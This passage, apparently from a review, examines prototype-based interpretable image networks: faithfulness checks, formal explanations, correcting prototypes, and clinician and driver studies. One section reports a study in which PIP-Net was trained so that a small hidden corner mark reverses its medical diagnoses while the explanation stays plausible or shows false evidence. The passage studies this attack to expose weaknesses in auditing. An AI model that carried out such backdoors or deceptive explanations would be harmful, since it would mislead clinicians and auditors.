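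*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) therefore uses a different method, tracing the similarity score back through the network to the pixels, and describes this step as post-hoc. Rudin's objection thus applies inside a model that is interpretable by design, because the highlighting, unlike the similarity score, does not help produce the decision.

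Sacha and colleagues devised a direct check for misplaced highlights, and Schlinge and colleagues extended it. The software adds noise to the image outside the highlighted box and computes the similarity again. If the box contains all the pixels that influence the match, the score should hardly change and the best match should stay in the same place. A large change means that the box left some of those pixels out.

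xDNN has no boxes to misplace, but it also gives no indication of where to look. An auditor can get some idea by covering one region of a scan at a time and measuring its similarity to the winning prototype. If covering the lungs makes little difference and covering the lettering in a corner makes a large one, the match probably depends on the lettering. This check is a post-hoc explanation too, with the usual risk of error. A grey square over the lungs creates an image unlike anything in the training data, and the network may react to the square itself.

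### Recognizing birds by their likeness to cars

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) took ProtoViT, a more recent part-prototype network, after it had been trained to classify birds. They replaced its prototypes with patches from photographs of cars, then readjusted the weights that turn similarities into a species. They also tried patches from 13 kinds of bird outside the classifier's 200 species. The table shows the accuracy on birds for three versions of ProtoViT.

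| Version | Original prototypes | Other birds as prototypes | Cars as prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

The best version lost only 1.5 points, but its explanations would have been absurd. When the DeiT-Small version recognized a least auklet, a small seabird, the strongest evidence was that the bird's eye resembled a car headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. Other matches linked black wings with black car doors, or blue feathers with blue paint.

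This probably works because the weights are adjustable. A photograph's similarities to 2,000 car patches locate it in feature space well enough for the weights to separate the species, much as a surveyor can fix a position from its distances to a few landmarks of any kind. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the prototypes make sense. Anyone would notice a car in a list of birds, but an unfamiliar bird is harder to spot, and even a careful reader might miss a patch of lung from the wrong disease.

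xDNN has no such weights. The nearest prototype decides, so cars would probably make a poor set of bird prototypes, although Baniecki and Biecek did not test this. xDNN has a simpler weakness. It decides by the stored list of numbers and never consults the displayed picture, so somebody could exchange all the picture files without changing a single label. An auditor should pass each displayed image through the feature network again and compare the result with the stored list. A small difference is normal, because prototypes drift during training, but a large one means that the picture does not belong to the rule.

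### Hidden marks in medical images

Baniecki and Biecek's other experiment concerned PIP-Net, a part-prototype network that represents each prototype by one of the numbers in its feature lists. PIP-Net stores no examples to compare inputs with, so the software illustrates each prototype with the training patches for which that number is highest.

Baniecki and Biecek trained PIP-Net to recognize malignant skin lesions and abnormal bone X-rays. They then altered the network so that a small mark in a corner of the image would reverse its decision, while the explanation stayed close to the one for the unmarked image. With the newest of three feature networks, the mark reversed 91 per cent of the decisions on skin lesions and 84 per cent of those on X-rays. Accuracy on unmarked images fell by 0.1 percentage points for skin lesions and 2.4 for X-rays. Another variant, which reversed 97 and 96 per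 cent of the decisions, also changed the explanation to show convincing but false evidence for the new label.

Someone who had examined every prototype in advance would not have found the fault, because the training patches shown contain no marks. However, the network highlighted the mark in some images, and in others the decision stayed the same.

Manipulating a model this way requires control over its training, and anyone with that control could corrupt a black-box network too, so the result is no reason to prefer black boxes. It does show that a hospital can't relax its security or testing because a model's predictions come with explanations. Baniecki and Biecek go further and call prototype-based networks "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". Their experiments show that tampering can make an explanation hide the reason for a decision, but not that explanations usually do so in models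 nobody has tampered with. The compression experiment is better evidence about those models, since nobody there set out to deceive.

Medical data that nobody has tampered with can also contain marks that act as triggers. Some photographs of skin lesions include coloured stickers, and X-rays often carry lettering. If stickers appear mainly beside benign lesions, a network may learn to treat a sticker as evidence that a lesion is benign.

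PIP-Net was also supposed to give no answer for unfamiliar images. When Baniecki and Biecek tested the skin and bone models on photographs of birds, the models classified about 65 per cent of them as familiar and gave an answer for every one. Baniecki and Biecek could not reproduce the better results that PIP-Net's developers had reported for other data.

Baniecki and Biecek suggest concept bottleneck models as an alternative. These models first predict features that people have named and labelled, such as the colour of a wing, and then use those features to choose a class. A wrong feature should be easier to notice when it has a name. Baniecki and Biecek acknowledge that no one had yet tried to hide triggers in such a model, so its greater security is still a conjecture.

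### Three networks on 22 measures

Schlinge and colleagues compared ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and ProtoPool, a network whose classes share prototypes. They used the same feature network in all three and applied 22 measures of explanation quality, 13 of them new. The table shows some of the results, averaged over four training runs. "Active" prototypes are those that score more than a tenth as high as the image's top-scoring prototype. The pruned ProtoPNet omits some prototypes that seemed to respond to the background.

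| Network | Bird prototypes | Active per bird image | Accuracy on birds | Accuracy on cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 2,000 | 1,348 | 70.2% | 82.6% |
| ProtoPNet, pruned | 1,892 | 1,262 | 69.1% | 81.8% |
| ProtoPool | 205 | 168 | 67.3% | 83.3% |
| PIP-Net | 858 | 68 | 74.0% | 85.8% |

An explanation that displays five prototypes leaves out nearly all of ProtoPNet's 1,348 active ones, but most of those have no weight for the predicted species. About 99.3 per cent of the weights are zero, which leaves an average of 14 nonzero weights per species. To understand why the model chose one species over another, a reader needs the weights and scores for both.

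PIP-Net also had the most stable explanations. When Schlinge and colleagues slightly changed the brightness, contrast and colours of each image, blurred and compressed it, and added noise, PIP-Net's best matches changed least in place and strength. PIP-Net is trained to assign the same prototype to two altered versions of each image, which prepares it for such changes. ProtoPNet's prototypes lay close together in feature space, even those of different species. Schlinge and colleagues take this as a sign that the prototypes stand for general shapes and colours rather than particular parts of a bird.

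They trained the networks differently from the original developers and expected this to reduce performance. Hoffmann and colleagues reached almost 80 per cent on the same birds with ProtoPNet, so a better-trained version might also do better on the other measures. PIP-Net scored best in this comparison, but it is also the network in which Baniecki and Biecek hid their marks. A prototype can respond very consistently to a sticker, and stability under small everyday changes does not protect a model from tampering.

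The counts and stability tests would work equally well for xDNN, but measuring where a match lies or how much it overlaps the background makes sense only for patches.

### How many similarities guarantee a decision?

In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) asked how much a reader must know about a case to be certain of the decision. An abductive explanation is a set of facts about a case such that every other case with the same facts receives the same label. Researchers usually use pixels as the facts, but Soria and colleagues use similarities to prototypes, which are easier for a person to interpret and much quicker for software to check.

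Their example is a small network that tells emperor penguins from royal penguins. It multiplies each similarity by a weight for each species and adds up the results.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score, first image | Score, second image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
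| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

The first image gets 47 points for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network chooses royal. If the software displays only the best match, the explanation is that the bird has a royal beak, with a score of 8. The second image has the same best match with the same score, but it gets 137 points for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network chooses emperor. The software would display the same explanation for both decisions, so that explanation can't be the whole reason for either.

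In this example, two matches are enough to explain the decision. If the reader also knows that the second-best match in the first image is the emperor neck patch, with a score of 3, they can infer that no remaining prototype scores higher than 3. Even in the worst case, royal wins by 95 points to 81. The second match completes the explanation by limiting the remaining scores, even though it favours the wrong species.

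Real networks need many more facts. Soria and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on seven image datasets, starting with ten prototypes per class. They then added matches, strongest first, until the prediction was certain. The table shows the average number of matches needed for five of the datasets.

| Images | Prototypes at the start | Needed for correct predictions | Needed for wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
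| Handwritten digits | 100 | 8.8 | |
| Ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | 100 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Cats and dogs | 370 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Cars | 1,960 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| Birds | 2,000 | 217.0 | 352.0 |

Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of the usual explanations, which show ten matches, are misleading. Their averages don't establish this for every image collection. Explanations for cars average 12.3 matches, but a few very long ones could produce that average even if ten matches were enough for most images. The average for birds is 217, which strongly supports the conclusion. They acknowledge that people can't make much use of an explanation that long.

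They also tried a geometrical method. If a patch is very close to one prototype, and that prototype is far from another, the patch must be far from the second one too. A single distance can therefore limit many others. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average for correct predictions to 6.6 facts. It worked badly for birds, where each fact concerns one prototype and one of the 49 grid cells. Correct predictions needed 671 facts on average, and wrong predictions needed all 98,000.

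Soria and colleagues suggest that a long explanation could warn that the prediction is wrong. The length probably depends in part on the margin between the winning class and the next one, which the software can compute with a single subtraction. The warning would be worth the extra work only if it caught errors that the margin missed. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) extends the method to newer prototype networks that measure similarity in other ways.

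The long explanations come from adding up many weighted scores, which xDNN doesn't do. It assigns the class of the single most similar prototype, so a reader who knows which prototype scored highest can be certain of the label.

The geometrical method can make the second part unnecessary. If all prototypes share one variance, a case must receive a prototype's label when its distance from that prototype is less than half the distance between that prototype and the nearest one of another class. In the earlier example with two features, the "maintain speed" prototype is 0.32 away from the nearest "brake" prototype, so any frame within 0.16 of it must be labeled "maintain". That distance corresponds to a similarity of 0.67, and the ordinary frame scored 0.80, which puts it within the limit. Engineers could calculate this limit for every prototype in advance and include it in the rule. With thousands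 of features and overlapping classes, many real images might fall outside all of the limits, which would be useful to know before anyone relied on the rule.

The guarantee covers only the numbers. If the network recognized a bird by the image's compression, the guarantee would still hold, but the reader would not learn that compression was the reason.

### Correcting a model through its prototypes

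The simplest correction is to delete a prototype that responds to the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues' pruning procedure for ProtoPNet removes prototypes that do not clearly belong to one class, which often seem to show background. In Schlinge and colleagues' comparison, it removed about 108 of the 2,000 bird prototypes. Accuracy fell by about one point, less than the variation between training runs. But the remaining prototypes overlapped the background about as much as before, so pruning had not changed what the network relied on.

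A person who knows the subject can better choose which prototypes a model should use. *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* (Nauta et al., 2023) applied the network to images of skin lesions and bone fractures. Some prototypes exposed problems in the data, such as lettering on X-rays, and the paper showed that people could correct the model by disabling unwanted prototypes. This is an advantage over an ordinary network, which has no single number that represents a feature such as a sticker and can be set to zero.

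The effect of disabling a prototype in PIP-Net is easy to predict because the model's weights are never negative, so a prototype can only add support to a class. If a sticker prototype supports "benign", removing it lowers the score for "benign" on images with stickers and leaves "malignant" unchanged. This shifts the scores toward the correct class when a malignant lesion has a sticker beside it, a case the model might otherwise have missed. But the features still contain information about the sticker, so another prototype that appears to show pale skin may also respond to it. Disabling the sticker prototype would leave that influence in place.

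Deleting a prototype that combines something useful with something unwanted removes both. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) presents YoursProtoP, a method for splitting such prototypes in PIP-Net. If a prototype responds to both heads and wings, for example, the user sorts some of its patches into two groups. The software then copies the prototype and trains the original to respond to one group and the copy to the other, keeping the rest of the network fixed. Finally, it briefly retrains the weights that connect the two prototypes to the classes.

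Checking hundreds of prototypes takes a long time, so YoursProtoP can also search for mixed ones. It checks whether a prototype's patches form separate groups in feature space, with at least two patches in each, and starts with the prototypes whose groups are furthest apart. Michalski and colleagues tested the method on artificial birds, whose correct parts are known exactly, and on photographs of birds, cars and pets. They report that the method made the prototypes more consistent without reducing the model's accuracy.

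However, the search finds only mixtures that the feature network already separates, because only those form distinct groups. If the network gives heads and wings almost the same numbers, their patches form a single group and the search misses the mixture. A user might still notice it in the pictures, but splitting it would be difficult because the fixed features barely distinguish the two. A prototype can also look consistent but respond to something invisible, such as the compression that all its patches share, in which case users would have no reason to split it.

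Corrections to xDNN face the same limitation. Suppose a "COVID" prototype matches new scans mainly because they come from the same scanner. If an engineer deletes that prototype, the next most similar one may well come from the same scanner too, since the deletion doesn't change the distances between the remaining cases. The engineer would have to add scans of healthy patients from that scanner, or change the feature network so that the scanner matters less.

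Engineers can't confirm from the pictures alone that any of these repairs worked. To test the sticker correction, they could digitally add a sticker to copies of malignant lesion photographs and count how often the label changes to "benign", both before and after the correction. If the count barely falls, the sticker still influences the decision through the remaining prototypes.

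## Experiments with clinicians and other users

Engineers can check whether a repair to a sticker prototype worked by counting the labels that changed, but that count doesn't show whether a dermatologist would have noticed the fault by looking at the prototypes. Experiments with people measure three outcomes, and the same display of prototypes can do well on one and badly on another.

Researchers can most easily measure whether people like or trust an explanation, because they only have to ask. They can also test whether people can predict what the model will do in a new case. The most important outcome for a patient is whether people catch the model's errors, rejecting its wrong answers while still accepting its right ones. A doctor might find a pair of similar scans convincing, correctly predict that the software will label the next such scan "clear", and still send a sick patient home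 because they didn't notice that the label was wrong.

The experiments below tested other prototype networks, or examples that people or separate software had chosen. Because none of them used xDNN, they are evidence about showing examples in general.

### Separating the answer from the explanation

Software that shows a prototype usually shows its answer too, so if doctors do better with the software than without it, the answer alone may be the reason. To measure what the prototype adds, researchers need a comparison group that sees the same answers without any explanation.

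Experiments also need to include cases where the software is wrong and report the results for those cases separately. Suppose doctors read 100 scans with software that is right about 80 of them. Doctors who see only the software's answers accept 76 of the 80 right ones and catch 6 of the 20 wrong ones, so they get 82 scans right. Doctors who also see prototypes accept all 80 right answers but catch only 2 of the wrong ones, so they also get 82 right. Overall accuracy is the same, but the doctors who see prototypes accept 18 of the software's wrong answers instead of 14.

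*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports an experiment in which physicians reviewed eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. The advice came either with or without a mark on the X-ray showing where the condition was visible. It was otherwise the same, so any difference between the two versions must come from the mark. But all the advice was correct, so if the marks had simply made physicians accept whatever they were told, that would have looked like a benefit.

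*Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared explanations in words with explanations in pictures, and it included cases where the AI was wrong. It found that explanations improved people's performance when the explanation and the AI's answer were both correct or both incorrect. A largely inaccurate explanation made people do worse when the AI was right, and a correct explanation led them to agree with the AI when it was wrong.

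Prototypes may be especially prone to that last problem. The prototype image shows a real patient whose diagnosis is usually well established, so it remains a good example of pneumonia even when the new patient does not have pneumonia. The reader can find the error only by comparing the two images, and the software has already picked a stored case that it rates as similar.

### Brain recordings

The largest reported benefit of a prototype network for clinicians comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Intensive care units use EEG to detect seizures and several related patterns that can also harm the brain. The differences between these patterns are gradual, and even experts often disagree about how to classify them.

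In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022) trained a network to sort 50-second EEG recordings into six classes: seizures, four other harmful patterns, and everything else. The network has 45 prototypes, each a real recording that at least 20 experts had labelled. Thirty each represent a single class, and the other 15 each represent a pair of classes, for recordings that lie between the two.

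Eight people completed the experiment, including a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors. None was an expert in reading EEG. They classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the software and once without. The software showed the recording, one prototype that the network rated as similar, and a bar chart of the network's probability for each class.

Average accuracy rose from 47 per cent without the software to 71 per cent with it. Everyone improved, by 11 to 39 points. They also took longer, at 32 seconds per recording instead of 25.

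Familiarity with the recordings does not explain the improvement. The five people who worked without the software first scored 27 points higher with it on average, and some of that gain could be due to seeing the recordings a second time. But the three who used the software first still scored 20 points higher with it, even though any benefit from familiarity would have raised their score without the software.

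The bar chart is a more serious problem, because any participant could have improved by choosing the class with the longest bar and ignoring the prototype. The participants' comments slightly support this explanation. One found the probabilities useful, and another wrote that the AI "seemed to struggle the most with coming up with comparable eeg".

A third session with SPaRCNet's bar chart and no prototype would have shown how much of the 24-point gain came from the answer. SPaRCNet, a black-box network for the same task, was a suitable comparison because the prototype network started from its weights and the two are about equally accurate, with average AUCs of 0.89 for SPaRCNet and 0.91 for the prototype network. When Barnett and colleagues repeatedly resampled the patients in the test set, the prototype network had the higher average AUC in only 77 per cent of the samples, so its small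 lead is uncertain.

The participants also agreed with each other more often when they had the software, in 62 per cent of comparisons instead of 47. They may have recognized the patterns better, but people who follow the same advice will agree more even when that advice is wrong. A hospital that relies on a second reader to catch the first reader's mistakes would lose some of that protection if both used the same software.

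Barnett and colleagues do not report how well people did when the network was wrong. The team also chose recordings on which the experts largely agreed, with equal numbers from each class, which made them easier than those in an intensive care unit. In the full test set, which was not balanced, the network's precision for seizures averaged only about 25 per cent across its possible settings. Clinicians in a real unit would therefore have to reject many false seizure alarms, and the experiment doesn't show whether a prototype would help them do so.

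All seven people who answered a survey afterwards felt that the session with the software had improved their ability to identify the patterns, but the scores provide little evidence of that. Without the software, the three people who had used it two weeks earlier scored 49 per cent, and the five who had not yet used it scored 46 per cent. A three-point difference between such small groups could easily be due to chance. People may have mistaken doing better with the software's help for an improvement in their own ability.

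### Chest X-rays with right and wrong advice

A larger experiment by Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues compared examples directly with highlighted regions and included wrong advice. The Radiological Society of North America describes it in a release, *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024). The researchers recruited 220 physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine.

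Each physician looked at eight chest X-rays and, after each one, received a diagnosis from a simulated AI assistant, which they could accept, modify or reject. The assistant's diagnosis was correct in three quarters of the cases. The assistant showed some physicians a box around the area that supposedly supported its diagnosis, and showed the others an earlier patient's X-ray as an example of that diagnosis. The table gives the share of the physicians' final diagnoses that were correct.

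| Advice | With a box | With an example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

When the advice was correct, physicians who saw an example made about twice as many errors as those who saw a box (14.7 per cent against 7.2). When the advice was wrong, about three quarters of the diagnoses were wrong with either explanation. The error rate was 2.5 points lower with examples, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Each physician received only two pieces of wrong advice, so the experiment could have missed a modest real difference.

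Even if that lead were real, the loss on correct advice means that, at these rates, examples would produce more correct diagnoses overall only if the assistant were wrong more than three quarters of the time. A hospital might still prefer examples if the errors they prevented were much more dangerous than the ones they added, but it would need better evidence that they prevent any.

The correctness of the advice affected doctors' accuracy far more than the form of the explanation did. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 59 points with examples and 69 with boxes, compared with correct advice, whereas changing the explanation altered it by at most 7.5 points. If the software's answer can change a doctor's accuracy by 60 points, a gain of 24 points, like the one for EEG, can't be attributed to the explanation when the experiment shows the answer and the explanation together.

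The physicians agreed with the assistant more readily, and after less thought, when it drew a box than when it showed examples, even when it was wrong. In this respect examples encouraged less over-reliance, which means accepting advice without checking it. But the extra time physicians spent on the examples did not lead them to catch noticeably more errors. Physicians who see a second X-ray instead of a box marking where to look have to work out which of many resemblances matters, which could explain why they took longer and were less accurate when the advice was correct.

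The assistant also stated how confident it was. Its example was a classic case of the disease when its confidence was high and a subtler one when it was low. For radiologists with correct advice, boxes had a clear advantage over examples only when the stated confidence was low. For the other physicians, boxes had a clear advantage only when it was high. Because the stated confidence and the type of example changed together, it is impossible to tell which made the difference. It would be worth testing them separately for xDNN, whose prototypes include both typical and unusual cases.

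This experiment did not use a prototype network. Radiologists prepared the examples to imitate a good system, so a feature network that matched the wrong images cannot explain the poor result. The experiment also lacked control groups that received advice without an explanation or no advice at all. It therefore shows that examples did worse than boxes when the advice was correct, but not whether examples are better or worse than advice alone.

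The examples were also limited because they always illustrated the assistant's own diagnosis. A physician who received a wrong diagnosis saw a typical case of the wrong disease and nothing to compare it with. Also showing an example of the second most likely disease might have made the error easier to see. The full version of the EEG software can display the nearest prototype from each of the three highest-scoring classes, but Barnett and colleagues showed only one prototype in their experiment. xDNN could offer the same display without extra computation, since it already scores every class.

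### Trust and preference

Many studies of explanations in medicine measure trust instead of errors. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a systematic review, includes seven studies of medical imaging. Four found that explanations were associated with greater trust, two found little or no effect, and one reached no clear conclusion. In one of these studies, about 70 per cent of the pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust in software for reading tissue images, and about 10 per cent disagreed.

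Whether such an increase is good depends on how often the software is right and whether people trust it in the right cases. The physicians in the chest X-ray experiment accepted the boxes quickly. This would probably have counted as a success in a survey of trust, but it was dangerous in the quarter of cases where the advice was wrong.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* measured how much clinicians trusted several versions of a screening tool. The reference version used the Centor score, a standard checklist of signs and symptoms, and received an average trust rating of 4.95. An AI version that explained its answer with examples received 4.82, which was not significantly lower. Ratings were significantly lower than the checklist's for an AI version that showed the contribution of each symptom (4.62) and for one that displayed the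 software's performance figures (4.65). The AI versions did not differ significantly from one another, so the study does not show that examples preserve trust better than other explanations.

If clinicians trust software less after seeing its performance figures, that may be reasonable, because the figures show how often it fails. A manufacturer that judged its displays only by how much clinicians trusted the software would have a reason to leave those figures out.

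People's preferences between explanations are an even weaker guide to whether the explanations are true. Borycki and colleagues asked people in an online questionnaire to rank three methods by how well their prototypes reflected the model's decision. The participants could not observe the model's calculation, so they could judge only whether the pictures seemed plausible. The team's own method, ProDG, came first, with an average rank of 1.85 against 1.95 and 2.20 for the other two, even though its generated pictures play no part in the classifier's decision.

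In a more objective part of the questionnaire, participants saw an image with two sets of prototypes, one generated from classes that the classifier responded to strongly and the other from random classes, and had to choose the set that fitted the image. They chose correctly 73 per cent of the time with ProDG on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and 57 and 59 per cent with the other two methods, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The prototypes therefore contained information that people could use to match them to an image. But the task tests picture matching, and a person who does well at it may still accept a wrong label that comes with a well-matched prototype.

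### Similar examples and typical examples

The choice of example can affect how many errors people catch. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) tested this with handwritten digits in Kannada, a script from southern India. They recruited 98 native English speakers online and showed them 36 digits, half of which the software had mislabeled. Each digit appeared with the software's label and three examples from the class it had chosen.

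One group saw the training images most similar to the new digit in the network's feature space, and the other saw images typical of the class. To find the typical images, the software computed a median image for each class, identified the regions that mattered most for recognizing the class, and chose the training images closest to the median in those regions. Ford and Keane's published formula for this choice does not include the new digit. Unless the software first narrows down the candidates by similarity, everyone who sees a digit labelled "four" gets the same three pictures of a four, much like a fixed set of prototypes.

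Participants rated how correct each label was on a scale from 1 to 5. The table compares the two groups.

| Measure | Similar examples | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of wrong labels | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rating of right labels | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Labels judged correctly | 65% | 70% |
| Labels misjudged | 21% | 17% |
| Time per digit | 15.7 s | 12.9 s |

People shown typical examples were more suspicious of the wrong labels and just as willing to accept the right ones. They made about two more correct judgements in 36. They were also faster, so they did not gain accuracy by taking more time. The judgements that were neither correct nor mistaken were presumably neutral ratings.

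The likely reason is that similar examples hide errors. When the software mistakes an untidy six for a four, the most similar fours in its memory will be untidy ones that look like a six, so the mistake looks sensible. A typical four looks different from the new digit, so the reader can see that something is wrong. Ford and Keane found that the typical examples were further from the new digit than the similar ones and closer to the centre of their class.

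This creates a conflict between faithfulness and usefulness. A faithful explanation of an xDNN decision has to show the most similar prototype, but when the decision is wrong, that prototype may also be the most misleading image available. Showing a typical case instead would help the reader but hide the actual reason for the decision. The software could display both and mark which one determined the label. For the missed chest scan, the reviewer would then see an ordinary healthy scan beside the scan of the unusual "healthy" patient that the software had matched.

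The participants did not notice that typical examples helped them more. The two groups did not differ significantly in how helpful they found the explanations, how much they trusted the system or how satisfied they were with it. For wrong labels, the group that did better rated its examples slightly less helpful, 3.11 against 3.27, though this could be chance. If Ford and Keane had only asked people for their opinions, they would have found no reason to prefer typical examples.

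It is uncertain how well the finding transfers to a clinic. English speakers who cannot read Kannada have little idea what a Kannada four should look like, whereas a radiologist already knows what a healthy chest looks like and may gain less from seeing one. The digits were also clean and centred. Half of the labels were wrong, and people may look less carefully when errors are rare, as they would be in any software a hospital was willing to use. There was no group without examples, so it is unclear whether the similar examples were better than none or made people worse at catching errors.

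### Predicting when a driving agent will fail

Someone who supervises an automated car needs to foresee its failures. Kenny, Tucker and Shah studied this with their prototype-wrapper network. According to Vamshi and Yang, that work showed that hand-picked prototypes helped users form an accurate picture of how an agent behaves and predict its successes and failures.

Vamshi and Yang then ran their own experiment with automatically selected prototypes in the CarRacing game, using two groups of 25 people. One group saw the prototypes, while the other read only that the car had learned to complete the track as fast as possible from millions of simulations, and that no explanation was available. Both groups looked at the same 20 scenes and rated on a five-point scale whether the car would drive safely.

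The car drove safely in all ten scenes from the ordinary game and failed in all ten from a modified game with new types of road and red obstacles. The two groups gave similar ratings for the ordinary scenes. For the modified scenes, people who had seen the prototypes gave lower safety ratings, while the other group tended to overestimate the car's safety. Vamshi and Yang plot these ratings but give no averages or statistical test, so the size and reliability of the difference are unclear.

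The choice of scenes makes the result hard to interpret. Every familiar scene was safe and every unfamiliar one was a failure, so a person could have predicted all 20 outcomes by assuming the car would fail whenever a scene looked strange, without understanding how it chooses its actions. The prototypes may have helped simply by showing people what the ordinary game looks like, which the other group had not been told. A few random screenshots from training might have worked equally well. The text given to the other group may also have raised its confidence, since "millions of simulations" sounds like thorough preparation.

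A supervisor still benefits from recognizing an unfamiliar situation. If prototypes make people more cautious on a kind of road that is new to the car, they could prevent accidents whether or not people understand the policy. But a minimum similarity score could provide some of the same protection automatically, without requiring a person to compare pictures while the car is moving.

Failures in familiar conditions would be a harder test. The highway rule that did not account for a fast vehicle behind on the left would fail on an ordinary motorway in good weather. An experiment would need both familiar scenes in which the car fails and unfamiliar scenes in which it copes to test whether prototypes help people foresee such failures. People who predicted failure only when a scene looked strange would then be wrong about both kinds. Adding a third group that saw random training scenes instead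 of prototypes would show whether the choice of examples matters.

Vamshi and Yang also asked participants to rate how well each prototype represented its action. The automatically selected example for acceleration did about as well as the one people had picked, while for the other actions participants slightly preferred the human choices. The ratings suggest that people can make sense of the automatically selected pictures, but they do not establish that either set would help a supervisor know when to take over driving.

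## A trial in a real car and the record of use in hospitals

Researchers at MIT and the self-driving car company Motional have tested explanations in a real car, with a safety driver ready to take over. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes how they built CW-Net, the concept-wrapper network, into the software that plans the car's path. *Nature* published a later version in September 2026. CW-Net developed out of prototype-wrapper networks, but it rates how well a situation fits named types, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", and contains no stored examples. The trial is therefore only indirect evidence about prototype rules.

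### Named types instead of stored scenes

The planner's inputs are the map, the route and a list of the objects around the car. It generates several candidate trajectories (paths the car could follow) and scores each by how closely it resembles human driving. The car then follows the highest-scoring one. The team had trained this planner on 80 hours of expert driving.

In the original planner, the last layer turned a list of numbers for each trajectory directly into a score. Kenny and colleagues replaced it with two layers. The first uses the same numbers to compute a value for each named type, and the second computes the score from those values alone. The team trained both layers together, using labelled scenes for the first and the original planner's choices for the second, and left the rest of the network unchanged. Zewe reports that the labelled data contained 130 million scenes.

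Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that this design gives up some benefits of prototypes. CW-Net can show that the car is stopping because the situation resembles training scenes labelled "approaching stopped vehicle", but not why it resembles them. With a prototype, an engineer could open the stored scene and look for what it has in common with the current one. In return, Kenny and colleagues expect types to be more robust and to show which part of the training data influences the car at a given moment. They suggest that future systems could use both.

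They call the explanations "causally faithful" because the planner's choice depends only on the type values. However, the planner computes these values separately for each candidate trajectory, and the dashboard displays only those of the chosen one. If "close to another vehicle" is 72 per cent for both stopping and driving on, it can't have decided between the two, even though the driver sees it prominently displayed. An engineer who wants to know why the car stopped therefore also needs the values for the rejected trajectories, just as an xDNN explanation needs the runner-up from another class.

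### Good driving with poor recognition

Kenny and colleagues first tested the planner in closed loop on nuPlan. The original planner was competitive with the best entries to the nuPlan challenge, though slightly weak at starting from a standstill. Adding CW-Net changed no driving measure by more than 1 per cent.

CW-Net was much worse at recognizing the named types. On data held back from training, its average precision was 23 per cent and its average recall 77 per cent. If a type with those rates applied to 100 scenes, CW-Net would recognize 77 of them and wrongly report the type in about 258 others.

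The planner can drive as well as before even when it has to rely on such unreliable labels, probably because the type values contain more than their names suggest. Whether a cyclist is nearby, for example, is the same for every candidate trajectory. If the values described only the scene, all the candidates would receive the same score and the planner could not choose between them. The values must therefore also reflect differences between the trajectories. Some of those differences may fit the names, since one path can come closer to a stopped vehicle than another, but the training does not guarantee this. The bird classifier that worked almost as well with car patches as prototypes showed a similar problem.

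The explanation is faithful in the sense that the values determine the planner's choice, but the names may not describe those values correctly. Engineers could test the names by changing one value at a time in recorded scenes. For example, raising "approaching stopped vehicle" for a trajectory that continues towards the supposed vehicle should make the planner less likely to choose that trajectory. If the change has no effect, or makes the planner more likely to choose it, the name is misleading.

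### Three events on a closed course

The road tests took place on a closed course or private lot, with an experienced safety driver, a support engineer and a researcher in the car. A screen showed the detected objects, the planned path and the type values as percentages. Tomov (2026) writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Motional's account of the project, that the planner was an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps". Kenny and colleagues describe three events in which the driver misunderstood the car.

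| Event | What the driver first thought | What the screen showed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car stopped near parked cars, just before a pick-up and drop-off area | The area made it stop | A high value for "close to another vehicle" | The driver moved the car away from the parked cars, and it set off |
| The car braked beside a traffic cone | The cone made it brake | A peak in "approaching stopped vehicle", with no vehicle there | The team removed the cone, and the car braked at the same place |
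| The car stopped for a cyclist | The planner had responded to the cyclist | Less than 1 per cent for "close to cyclist" | The driver became more cautious, and later analysis found that a separate system had stopped the car |

In the first event, the value for "close to another vehicle" fell when the driver moved the car, as the explanation predicted. But moving the car changed its position relative to everything around it. Moving the parked cars instead would have been a cleaner test. The planner's weakness at starting from a standstill might also have contributed. Across all the tests, this value predicted when the car would stop and start again, but that does not establish the cause either, because a car near other vehicles usually moves slowly whatever the reason.

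Kenny and colleagues also used a variant of CW-Net's architecture for this event, so the result may not carry over to the main version.

The second test was better because the team removed the cone and changed nothing else. The car still slowed in almost exactly the same way, and the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" rose and fell as before, so the cone clearly did not cause the braking. On Kenny and colleagues' measure of the distance between two curves, the runs with and without the cone differed by 1.12 for one quantity and 1.6 for the other, while randomly chosen events differed by more than 200 on average.

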